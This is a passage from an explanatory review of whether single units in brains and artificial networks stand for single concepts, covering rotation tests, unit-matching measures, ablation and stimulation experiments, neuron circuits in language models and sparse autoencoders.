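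Brown and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and randomly rotated the sums in its first layer just before the nonlinear function. They froze that layer, retrained all the later ones, and then did the same with the second layer, the third and so on. Retraining did not make up for the rotations, and errors increased about as much as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Rotating one layer at a time also reduced accuracy, especially in the deeper layers.

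The experiment proves that some sets of axes work better than others in such a network, but it does not show that the units match concepts. A network's calculations might depend on its own axes even if nobody could name what each axis represents.

Bird tested whether the nonlinear function determines which axes are special. The experiments used small autoencoders, which are networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it. In these networks, the nonlinear function acted along directions other than the units' own axes. One network had 24 units and 48 such directions. To see where the activations lay, Bird swept a cone through the activation space and counted how many inputs produced activations within about 26 degrees of its centre.

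After training, the counts rose whenever the cone passed some of the function's directions, in some cases to about 90% of the inputs, but not when it passed the units' own axes. Units in ordinary networks are therefore special only because the nonlinear function usually acts along their axes. The networks were small, and the activations clustered around only some of the 48 directions, so features do not always form along the directions in which the function acts.

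In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether some axes make a network better at its task. They trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding half for matching the units in one layer of a reference network and the other half for differing from them. The networks rewarded for matching were more accurate for every layer tested, and the difference was larger for deeper layers.

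This fits the idea that good axes help, but the measure of matching also depends on the distances between inputs. Networks rewarded for differing may have lost useful distances as well as useful axes. A cleaner experiment would keep the distances fixed and change only the axes.

### Comparing the units of different systems

Most of the usual methods for comparing a network with a brain, or with another network, can't detect special axes. In representational similarity analysis, for example, researchers list the distances between every pair of inputs in each system and correlate the two lists. Rotating a system's axes changes none of the distances, so it can't change the result. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, point out that several other popular measures are also unaffected by rotation. A researcher who used only these measures could find a perfect match between two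 systems that had no similar units.

Khosla and Williams proposed a measure that pairs up units instead. When two networks have the same number of units, it finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average correlation. For networks of different sizes, it divides each unit's share among several partners:

s = max Σ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i in one network and unit j in the other, and Pᵢⱼ is the share assigned to that pair. If one network has three units and the other has six, the shares must add up to 1/3 for each unit in the smaller network and 1/6 for each unit in the larger one.

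A simpler rule would pair each unit with its best partner, even if another unit already has the same partner. This rule favours large networks. For example, if two networks of three units each have nothing in common, and a third network contains copies of all six units, the simple rule matches each small network perfectly to the large one. Soft matching gives a score of 0.5, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart in the small one. Using their soft-matching measure, Khosla and Williams found more similarity between individual units than chance would produce, even in deep layers of artificial networks and in brains.

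*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025; full account in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) extended this to several brain systems and to networks trained on natural images or sounds. In the brain data, the units were neurons or voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures. The native axes matched across people, across artificial networks, including ones with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that processed the same sense. Randomly rotating the axes reduced the agreement.

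The match between networks and brains is the most informative of these results. Patches of visual cortex that respond to faces or places might exist because faces and places matter to people. They have no such importance to a classifier, yet it develops similar axes. The voxel results are weaker evidence about single neurons, because a voxel can respond mostly to faces if face-selective neurons lie close together, or if each neuron in it is only slightly biased towards faces.

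Khosla and colleagues also found that the native axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages. In the first table, for example, the dog picture activates one native axis but two rotated ones. In a layer of 100 units, a rotation could turn one active unit into 100 weakly active ones. Keeping the native axes would therefore save a brain energy and wiring. Robinson (2025) lists such savings among the current hypotheses about why specialised neurons emerge, along with sparse coding and the nonlinear function itself.

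Some neuroscientists regard the tuning of single units as secondary. *Hyperalignment* describes a method for comparing people's brain scans that mixes one person's voxel responses until the patterns match another's. The method is based on the hypothesis that people's brains encode the same information differently. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) reports that, after such alignment, people's responses to natural scenes share a very large number of dimensions.

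These results do not contradict those of Khosla and colleagues. Researchers using hyperalignment choose new axes before they compare people, so the method would succeed whether or not the original axes matched. Researchers would have to find that randomly rotated axes match just as well across people to show that the original axes are arbitrary.

A more direct challenge comes from Brown and colleagues, who compared networks trained from different random starting weights. They paired the units of two image classifiers and measured how closely the pairs agreed. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed the agreement. At most of the widths tested, two trained networks agreed less than two untrained ones. The researchers concluded that a network needs suitable axes, but that many different sets of axes are suitable.

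Brown and colleagues did not compare the trained networks' agreement with that of rotated axes, so the trained units may still partly match beyond what rotated axes would show. Untrained units may agree mainly because they all respond to simple properties such as brightness. Training could then reduce the raw agreement while increasing the advantage of the networks' own units over rotated axes. Units in later layers also matched much better when two networks shared frozen early layers, and for some architectures sharing two blocks of layers was enough to produce this improvement.

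### Twelve language models

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (November 2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues applied the rotation test to 12 language models from six families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Their "units" are the coordinates of the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to, rather than the neurons inside the MLP layers. No nonlinear function acts separately on each coordinate, so there is less reason to expect these units to be special.

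They compared the coordinates with three kinds of target:

- **Other language models.** The models processed the same 627 sentences.
- **Human brains.** Nine people read those sentences in a scanner, and the researchers selected the most reliable voxels in areas specialised for language.
- **Linguistic features.** These included correct and incorrect endings on made-up words, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and category membership (caterpillars are insects, not gems). People's ratings of words supplied the rest, covering sensory qualities and emotional ones such as pleasantness.

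For each target, the researchers found the best-correlated coordinate and tested it on new inputs. They averaged the results over ten random rotations.

| Target | Average advantage of native axes, in correlation | Models with an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of another model | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
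| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

On average, native axes did better than rotated ones on every target. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent result, but the differences are small. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. Squaring these correlations gives about 7% and 6% of the variance, so in either case a coordinate in one model is a poor predictor of any single coordinate in another.

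The brain correlations fell from 0.065 to 0.054 (a 17% loss) and from 0.071 to 0.052 (27%). Such low values are expected when a single coordinate has to predict a noisy voxel, but they also mean that the native axes predict very little of each voxel's activity.

De Varda and colleagues used the simple rule that allows several targets to share a partner, which favours wide models. This could inflate the scores but not the advantage of native axes over rotated ones, because rotation doesn't change a model's width.

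They also searched for the rotation that scored highest on each target. The rotation they found beat the native axes in all 12 models on every target, by a wide margin for other models and linguistic features and a smaller one for the brain. The search started from the native axes and improved them step by step, so an even better rotation may exist. In Khosla and colleagues' work on vision and hearing, the native axes came much closer to the best rotation.

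The best rotation might have an unfair advantage if each feature needed a different one. De Varda and colleagues checked this by fitting one rotation to all the linguistic features together, and it did just as well. But the features amount to only 23 labels or ratings, and the models have hundreds of axes or more, so one rotation can easily give each of these its own axis as long as their directions do not overlap much. The result does not show that a single rotation could do this for every feature in the model, and superposition would make that impossible.

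The researchers also trained a linear decoder for each feature and measured how its weights were distributed. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in a few coordinates with native axes than with rotated ones. The researchers suggest that concentrating information this way could keep different computations from interfering with one another. However, the model's later layers may not read features the way these decoders do.

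To find out when the advantage appears, they used Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They compared pairs of same-sized models that had started from different random weights. Before training, the average advantage of native axes was 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. By the end it had risen to 0.014, so the architecture alone explains little of the advantage. Most of the increase came after about 60 billion tokens of training, and the advantage was still growing in the last saved copies.

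### Why the residual stream might have special axes

The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, is one possible cause. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, a measure of how much the error would change if the weight changed slightly. If the gradients for two weights are 4 and 1, it changes the first weight four times as much as the second. Adam, the optimiser commonly used for language models, divides each weight's change by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so on the first step it changes both weights by the same amount.

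If we rotated the coordinates so that the whole gradient lay along one of them, Adam would change only that coordinate. The path of training therefore depends on the axes, unlike in plain gradient descent. In 2024, Caples and Neuhaus identified Adam as a cause of special axes in the residual stream. If Adam tends to put features on individual coordinates, and different models learn many of the same features, the models' coordinates will match each other better than rotated ones would.

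De Varda and colleagues suggest that the coordinates may also inherit their tuning from MLP neurons, which do have a nonlinear function. Each neuron adds to many coordinates of the stream, in proportions set by its output weights. If a coordinate gets most of its input from a few neurons, it will respond to much the same things as they do. Adam could encourage this, because it adjusts each output weight separately. Researchers could test this by checking whether the coordinates that match best across models get their input from neurons that also match across models.

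The model does not seem to need these special axes. Brown and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that transformers can learn residual stream representations that do not depend on the axes. Such transformers are quite different from the image classifiers that failed when Brown and colleagues rotated the inputs to the classifiers' nonlinear functions.

### Why hard tasks might lead to the same units

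*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for matching units in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each unit. It builds on Cao and Yamins's earlier idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them are more likely to be alike.

Two networks can match weakly or strongly. In a weak match, each unit in one network is a weighted sum of units in the other, plus a constant. In a strong match, each unit corresponds to a single unit in the other network, apart from a change of scale. It can be proved that if two networks match weakly in two successive layers, and the task uses every unit in the first layer, then the first layer also matches strongly.

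The proof for rectifiers depends on where their outputs bend. A rectifier's output is flat for negative inputs and rises for positive ones, so it bends at zero. Suppose network A has two units with inputs z₁ and z₂, and network B has the same inputs rotated by 45 degrees. The outputs of A bend where z₁ = 0 or z₂ = 0, while those of B bend where z₁ + z₂ = 0 or z₁ = z₂. A weighted sum of A's outputs can change how sharply they bend, but it can't move the bends. The next layers of A and B therefore cannot match even weakly. A weak match would require each unit in B to be zero for exactly the same inputs as some unit in A, making the B unit a rescaled copy of the A unit.

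The task makes use of a unit if some inputs fall on each side of the bend and the next layer gives the unit's output some weight. Let m be the smallest number of such units with which the layer can solve the task to a given standard, and d the number of units in the layer. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the share of units with an exact match is at least

m / d

If the task needs at least 300 units, at least 75% of the units in a 400-unit layer must match, but the theorem guarantees a match for only 7.5% of the units in a 4,000-unit layer. A second set of theorems shows that if two networks are close to the smallest possible for a hard task and match weakly in their last layer, the match extends back through all the earlier layers.

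The argument is a convincing explanation of why units could recur, but it's hard to say how far it applies to real networks. Nobody knows m for a task such as predicting text, and large models probably have many more units than the minimum. Real networks also never match exactly, although Yamins and Nayebi have versions of their theorems for approximate matches. The partial agreement that Brown and colleagues found suggests ordinary image classifiers are some way from the ideal case.

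Yamins and Nayebi also conclude that, for hard enough tasks, it hardly matters which measure researchers use to compare networks with brains, because a match on one implies a match on the others. But Khosla and colleagues found that measures sensitive to axes could distinguish between models that standard measures rated about equally. Either the models were too far from the ideal case, or the standard measures accepted matches too loose for the theorem to apply. De Varda and colleagues found their small advantage in the residual stream, which the theory does not cover because no nonlinear function acts on its coordinates one by one.

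### A special axis can still carry several concepts

De Varda and colleagues distinguish between two properties that can make an axis special, which are recurring in independently trained systems and matching a feature that people can interpret. An axis can have the first property without the second. For example, two networks might both develop a unit for some regularity in text that no linguist has described. Comparing the networks would reveal this unit, but testing for labelled features would not.

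A unit can be a better axis than random ones and still respond to more than one concept. For example, a layer might represent 1,000 independent concepts that vary equally, and one unit's activation might be 0.8 times the value for "explosives" plus 0.6 times the value for "cookery". The unit's correlation with explosives is 0.8, compared with about 0.11 for the best axis after a typical random rotation. It passes the rotation test easily, but 36% of its variance comes from cookery, so an engineer who used it as an alarm for explosives would get false alarms from recipes.

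The small advantage in the residual stream is therefore compatible with heavy superposition there. It is also compatible with Cammarata's much higher estimate of how many MLP neurons have one main job, since those neurons apply a nonlinear function and the stream's coordinates do not. Researchers could compare the two directly by running the same rotation test on the MLP neurons of these 12 models.

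## What changes when units are removed or stimulated

A unit may respond to only one concept, and be the best axis for it in its layer, even if the rest of the system doesn't use it. *Sense and the Single Neuron* (Parker and Newsome, 1998) makes this point about the brain and lists seven criteria for linking neurons to perception. Two of them require intervention. Stimulating the neurons should change what the animal reports, and removing them should impair its perception, even if only slightly or briefly.

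### Necessity and sufficiency

A unit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it, and nothing else, disrupts the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the experimenter keeps that unit and removes the others that might also support it. Stimulation tests a related kind of sufficiency, whether activity in the unit can produce the behaviour without its usual cause. The same definitions apply to a group of units removed, kept or stimulated together.

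Removing or stimulating a group of units can give different results from doing the same to each unit individually. In the table, units A and B both respond to dogs, and a later stage normally does too.

| What the later stage needs | Remove A | Remove A and B | Keep only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit | still works | fails | still works |
| Both units | fails | fails | fails |
| Unit B (A is idle) | still works | fails | fails |

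Removing only A does not show whether it is redundant or idle, but keeping only A does. The top row also shows that a group of units can be necessary even when no single unit in it is.

### Motion-selective columns in area MT

The middle temporal area (MT) of a monkey's visual cortex suits such experiments because over 90% of its neurons prefer a direction of motion, and neurons with the same preference lie together in columns. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments in which monkeys watched a cloud of dots. Some dots moved together in one direction while the rest jumped about at random, and the monkeys reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. The task was harder when fewer dots moved together.

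The researchers first destroyed a few square millimetres of MT. The next day, a monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to reach the same accuracy. Its motion judgements were worse only in the half of the visual field opposite the damage, and it could still judge the orientation of faint stationary stripes as well as before. MT therefore seemed necessary for judging motion, but the monkey recovered within a week of daily practice. Another monkey, which lost the whole of MT on one side, had a permanent but partial impairment, so pathways outside MT must have taken over some of the motion processing.

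Removal alone could not rule out that MT merely keeps active another area, which judges the motion. Stimulation made that unlikely. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) used a weak current to excite neurons within about 85 micrometres of an electrode on a random half of the trials. The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those it biased the monkey's judgements towards the direction the neurons preferred. Chance alone would have produced about three significant effects, counting both directions.

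At one site, the current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move in the neurons' preferred direction, and at another site, 20.1%. Stimulating two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart, with opposite preferred directions, biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. The effect mostly disappeared when the dots were outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered.

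These results are strong evidence that the monkey's brain uses activity in a column as a sign of motion in a particular direction, whatever caused the activity. A column therefore resembles a labelled line, but the label belongs to a cluster of neurons, as in the laser experiments on taste cortex. Later experiments let monkeys report any direction instead of one of two. Neurons with widely different preferences jointly influenced the answer, so the brain does not simply follow the most active column. It seems to treat the columns as labelled inputs to a population code.

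### Stimulating single cells and chosen groups

An electrode excites whatever is near it, but researchers can also stimulate one cell at a time. According to *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, stimulating one neuron in the barrel cortex, which processes touch from a rodent's whiskers, has a weak but statistically significant effect on behaviour. Stimulating one neuron in the thalamus, an earlier stage of the same pathway, does not. Among excitatory neurons in the cortex, those that respond to touch are the most likely to affect behaviour when stimulated individually, according to *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance*.

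In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) tested how many neurons in barrel cortex must be active for a mouse to detect the activity. They gave the neurons a light-sensitive protein and used a laser to activate chosen cells. They first trained the mice to lick for a reward when light activated a whole patch of cortex, then dimmed the light and moved on to groups of 200 neurons and fewer. The mice began to detect the stimulation when about 14 neurons were active, and their performance levelled off at about 37.

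The researchers had chosen the neurons for how clearly they produced the protein, not for what they normally responded to, so the mice reported only that something had happened. *Optoception* found that mice could learn to use stimulation of several brain regions as a cue, in some cases when the stimulation was a single pulse of light. Such experiments show that the rest of the brain can use the activity of a few cells, but they don't show that the activity had a label before training.

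Effects that depend on the neurons' tuning are better evidence of a label. According to *Optogenetic stimulation of the primary visual cortex drives activity*, one group found that stimulating V1 neurons in monkeys made faint stimuli easier to detect if the stimuli matched what the neurons preferred. *Columnar Lesions* cites work in which activating a few V1 neurons in mice disrupted the animals' ability to tell vertical from horizontal stripes.

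Mouse V1 has no columns for orientation, so an electrode cannot activate only neurons that prefer vertical stripes. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* used light to activate scattered V1 neurons with a shared preference while the mouse saw no image. A decoder trained only on responses to real stripes could classify the resulting activity. This suggests the stimulation partly imitated vision, but only the mouse's behaviour could show what it perceived.

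The effect of stimulating a group of neurons varies with the group's size and the conditions of the experiment. Dalgleish and colleagues found that the more neurons they activated, the more the surrounding network suppressed other neurons. In *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, activating V1 neurons with the same preference had opposite effects on the rest of the network depending on how many were activated. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* notes that effects on behaviour can also fade over repeated trials or reverse when the animal's state changes.

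Mice can notice the activation of tens of neurons, but in an earlier experiment, destroying tens of neurons in barrel cortex had no effect on behaviour. The mice in that experiment only had to detect a touch. *Columnar Lesions* reports that mice can do this even after much larger lesions there, so the earlier result doesn't show that the destroyed neurons do nothing. Locating an object with a whisker did depend on barrel cortex, so that task would be a better test of whether a few neurons matter.

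### Class-selective units in image networks

Removing a unit from an artificial network is much easier, because a researcher can set its activation to zero and run the same test pictures again. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues did this in three image classifiers. They scored each unit's selectivity by comparing its average activations, as in the example of the dog unit, and checked whether removing the most selective units harmed performance the most.

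Removing more selective units did not generally do more harm. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and harm was only 0.095. In a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers had no clear relationship.

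Morcos and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. These networks lost accuracy faster than normally trained ones as the researchers removed more units at random. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them could mislead people about how networks work.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They studied a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place and found a unit that responded to beds. Removing it reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Spread over 365 classes, those two losses lower the average by 0.1 points.

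For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit reduced accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class. Removing a unit for waterfalls reduced accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing a more selective unit did more damage to the class it affected most but less damage overall, so the two studies are compatible.

The largest of 365 losses in class accuracy will often look impressive by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore rotated the layer's axes at random, removed one rotated direction at a time and restored the original axes. The worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than when they removed real units. This is better evidence for the units than the rotation tests based on correlation, because it tests how the network uses each axis.

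The network seems to rely on several units to recognize each class, and to use each unit for more than one class. The bed unit does not correspond to a single class, because several kinds of room contain beds, and removing it reduced accuracy more for youth hostels than for bedrooms. Removing the five most important units for a class reduced its accuracy by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing the top ten reduced it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

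*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units mattered for most classes and others for only a few. Removing units even improved accuracy for some classes, possibly because those units had contributed to misclassifications. For example, if the network sometimes mistook hospital wards for bedrooms because of their beds, removing the unit that responds to beds could help it classify wards correctly.

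### Training selectivity up and down

Removing a unit from a finished network shows what happens when a network loses something it learned to rely on. It does not show whether the network needed a selective unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the quantity that the network minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

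A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A score of 0.35 means that a unit's average activation is about twice as high for the class that activates it most as for the others, and 0.22 means about 1.6 times as high. In a CIFAR-10 network, the penalty could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested.

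Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the most selective weighted sums of units, in case the penalty had only shifted selectivity from single units to combinations of them. These sums had become less selective too, except in the last layers.

A network could also lower the score by adding a constant to its activations. A unit that averages 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else scores 1. If both averages rise by 9, the score falls to 0.05, but the next layer can simply subtract the 9. A comparison that ignores rotations and added constants showed that the penalised networks had also changed in other ways. But added constants could still explain some of the fall in selectivity, so the factor of 20 may overstate how much the code changed.

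The experiments are good evidence that image classifiers don't need highly class-selective units. They provide less evidence about units for other concepts, such as beds or wheels, because the researchers rewarded and penalised only selectivity for the classes.

### A hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

In language models, researchers can test much narrower behaviours than classifying photographs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used pairs of sentences to estimate how much each MLP neuron influenced the choice, and kept the most influential neurons as a candidate circuit. They then set neurons outside this circuit to their average activations.

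Let m be the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb, averaged over sentences. The circuit's faithfulness is

(m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

where m(circuit) is the difference when only the circuit works normally, m(none) the difference when no neurons do, and m(model) the difference in the intact model. Suppose these are 3.8, 0.5 and 4. The faithfulness is then 3.3/3.5, or 0.94, so the circuit is nearly sufficient. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but replaces m(circuit) with the difference when the circuit is removed and everything else works. If that is 0.6, completeness is 0.03. Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means that the neurons outside the circuit can't do the job without it.

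About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so 200 is less than one in 2,000. There may be even fewer distinct neurons, because the researchers counted a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. But the sentences followed four simple templates, and ordinary writing might require other neurons too.

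Arora and colleagues also built circuits from the coordinates of each MLP layer's output instead of its neurons, and these circuits had to be about 100 times as large. The output coordinates have no nonlinear function of their own, so this result fits the evidence that such functions make neurons' axes special. Neurons are a good basis for describing this behaviour, but it takes a circuit of 100 of them rather than a single neuron for "plural".

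### Six neurons for the word after "an"

Arora and colleagues chose the behaviour first and then looked for its neurons. Shilov and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, searching the same model for groups of neurons and then finding out what they did. Their method had four steps:

1. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated how much each neuron influenced the model's most likely next token, and kept the top five neurons in each layer.
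2. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. They divided the resulting network of links into groups of up to 128 neurons, using six settings that gave coarser or finer divisions.
4. They tested the groups on another ten million prompts by setting neurons to zero.

They measured changes in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 if the predictions stay the same. If the model was originally certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.2 means the token's probability has fallen to 82%, and 0.7 means it has fallen to 50%.

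A group had to pass three tests in the same set of layers. It counted as necessary if removing it caused a divergence of at least 0.7, and as sufficient if keeping it while removing the other neurons in those layers caused a divergence of at most 0.2. Removing the group along with those other neurons also had to cause a divergence of at least 0.7, because otherwise any group would seem sufficient in layers that did not matter. The researchers always kept a few neurons that were influential on more than a fifth of all prompts.

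One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel sound after "an". The model normally continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but chose "crucial" when the six neurons were removed. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing them caused a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only the six and four of the always-influential neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

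The researchers then tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests. Apart from these six and four that they always kept, they removed all the other neurons in the six layers.

| Neurons kept, by layer | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six (2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14) | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
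| 14 only | 0.68 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can produce most of the group's effect alone, but other members can replace it when it is missing. An experimenter who removed the neurons one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Shilov and colleagues compare the group to voters who have unequal influence but can partly stand in for one another.

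Some groups are less redundant. In one, seven neurons across four layers help the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". The other six could not make up for the loss of one particular neuron, whose removal raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model had been certain of its prediction, a divergence of 7.37 would mean that the probability it gave that prediction fell to less than 0.1%.

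That is the clearest case here of a behaviour depending on a single neuron, but the researchers had already removed nearly all the other neurons in the group's layers. Some of those might have provided a backup in the intact model. The neuron also seems to help copy many names, so it would be wrong to call it a neuron for any one of them.

### How much of the model such groups explain

At least one group passed all three tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping the size of each group and the number of times each neuron appeared the same. The shuffled groups passed on about 3% of prompts. In a smaller experiment that compared real and shuffled groups under the same conditions, the figures were 9.94% and 2.91%. The real groups clearly do better than chance, though some of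 their successes may depend more on which neurons are generally influential than on how they are grouped.

A prompt counts as explained if a group of neurons accounts for the contribution of a single layer, which is much less than explaining the whole prediction. On 3.3% of prompts, one group accounted for at least 12 layers. A group of no more than 16 neurons still accounted for at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

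A language model sorted the groups found at one setting by function. Groups for common phrases such as "each other" made up 42% of the total. Grammar groups made up 3%, but they covered 15% of the prompts that the sorted groups explained. Groups for retrieval and computation, including recalling facts and arithmetic, covered only 3% of those prompts. Small groups may therefore be more typical of frequent, routine choices than of knowledge about rare subjects.

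The 10.3% figure is not an upper limit, because the method examines only the last position in the prompt and would miss a calculation that involves neurons at several positions. The method also puts each neuron in only one group at each setting, although a neuron may take part in several.

### Redundancy and the one-to-one claim

Several different pairs of the six neurons that handle "an" can produce nearly normal predictions, so more than one neuron carries the concept. Each neuron could still respond to only one concept. As a group, the six have one function, since 99.7% of the prompts on which the full group passed the tests ended in "an". Individual neurons may also do other things elsewhere, which the tests did not check.

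Each of the six neurons can contribute to the choice of word without being necessary for it, so the system may use a neuron for a concept even if removing that neuron does not change the word. Redundancy therefore matters more for controlling a model than for monitoring it. To stop a behaviour, an engineer would need to find the whole group, which testing neurons one by one would not reveal.

### Compensation and unnatural activations

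Part of a system can also take over a job it didn't do before the damage, as may have happened when the monkeys recovered from lesions in MT. An artificial network can't relearn anything while its weights stay fixed, but changes during training can have a similar effect. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout in one layer, some of its reliance on individual units shifted to the layer before. Removing a unit from the dropout layer did less damage to any one class, while removing units from the earlier layer did more.

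Ablating a unit can also damage performance because later layers receive activations they never normally receive. Neither zero nor the unit's average activation is a safe replacement for every unit. If a unit has an activation of 10 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest, zero is its usual value, and its average of 0.5 never occurs. If a unit always varies between 9 and 11, its average is within its normal range, but zero is far outside it. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Arora and colleagues used averages for their main results because zeros can produce unusual activations.

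Something similar may have happened with the six neurons for "an". Removing them caused a median divergence of 4.99, but removing nearly all the neurons in the same layers caused only 3.15. Perhaps the remaining neurons make words such as "crucial" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them. The partly disabled layers might also produce a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. In either case, the divergence is a poor measure of how much the six neurons contribute.

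Even removing a unit cleanly does not show what information it supplies, as the pacemaker neuron illustrated. For visual cortex, *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination* distinguishes an instructive role, in which an area sends later areas information about which stimulus is present, from a permissive role, in which it only keeps them responsive. The stimulation experiments in MT are more convincing because the monkeys' answers shifted towards a direction that the researchers could predict from the neurons' tuning.

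## Learned features and sparse networks as ways to get one unit per concept

Many neurons respond to more than one concept, and some share a single job, like the six that handle "an". Researchers who want one unit per concept can either leave the model unchanged and recode its activity in terms of new units, or train a different network under conditions that encourage each unit to specialise.

### How a sparse autoencoder recodes a layer

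A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of a larger model. Its encoder turns the layer's activations a into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(Ea + b), â = Df + c

E and D are matrices of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each column of D is a direction in the layer's activation space, and the columns together form a dictionary. A learned feature is one entry fᵢ with its column dᵢ. In the standard version, training minimises

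‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The columns usually have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by halving every fᵢ and doubling every column. Many recent versions have no penalty and instead keep only the k largest entries, a rule called TopK.

For example, when three features share two units, a dictionary with one column for each feature's direction can give each feature its own entry. In practice, nobody knows the directions in advance, so training has to find them.

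A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of rebuilding the activations it receives. Like a neuron, each of its features has one direction that activates it and another that it adds to the output. A transcoder can therefore replace the layer's computation, whereas an autoencoder only describes the layer's activations.

### From visual cortex to language models

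In 1996 the vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used this objective in a model of V1. Their model rebuilt small patches of natural photographs as sums of a few patterns, and learned the patterns by minimising reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity. The learned patterns were small patches of oriented stripes, much like the Gabor functions that physiologists fit to V1 neurons. The result suggests that V1 neurons prefer edges because edges describe natural scenes compactly. The model searched for the best patterns for each image separately, which was slow. An autoencoder's encoder replaces that search with a single step.

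*From superposition to sparse codes* describes how this idea was later applied to language. In 2015, for example, Faruqui and colleagues converted word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words, into sparse ones. They used a single axis to select each group of words and asked people to spot the word that did not belong. People were right 57% of the time with the original axes and 71% with the sparse ones.

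In 2023 Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to the small language model whose median neuron had scored 0 for interpretability, and found features that were much easier to interpret than its neurons. In 2024 its researchers trained dictionaries of up to 33.5 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main models. Some features seemed to respond to deception or to security flaws in code, and fixing a feature at a high value changed the model's output to match. Shi and colleagues caution that the researchers selected these successes and tuned the strength of each intervention by hand.

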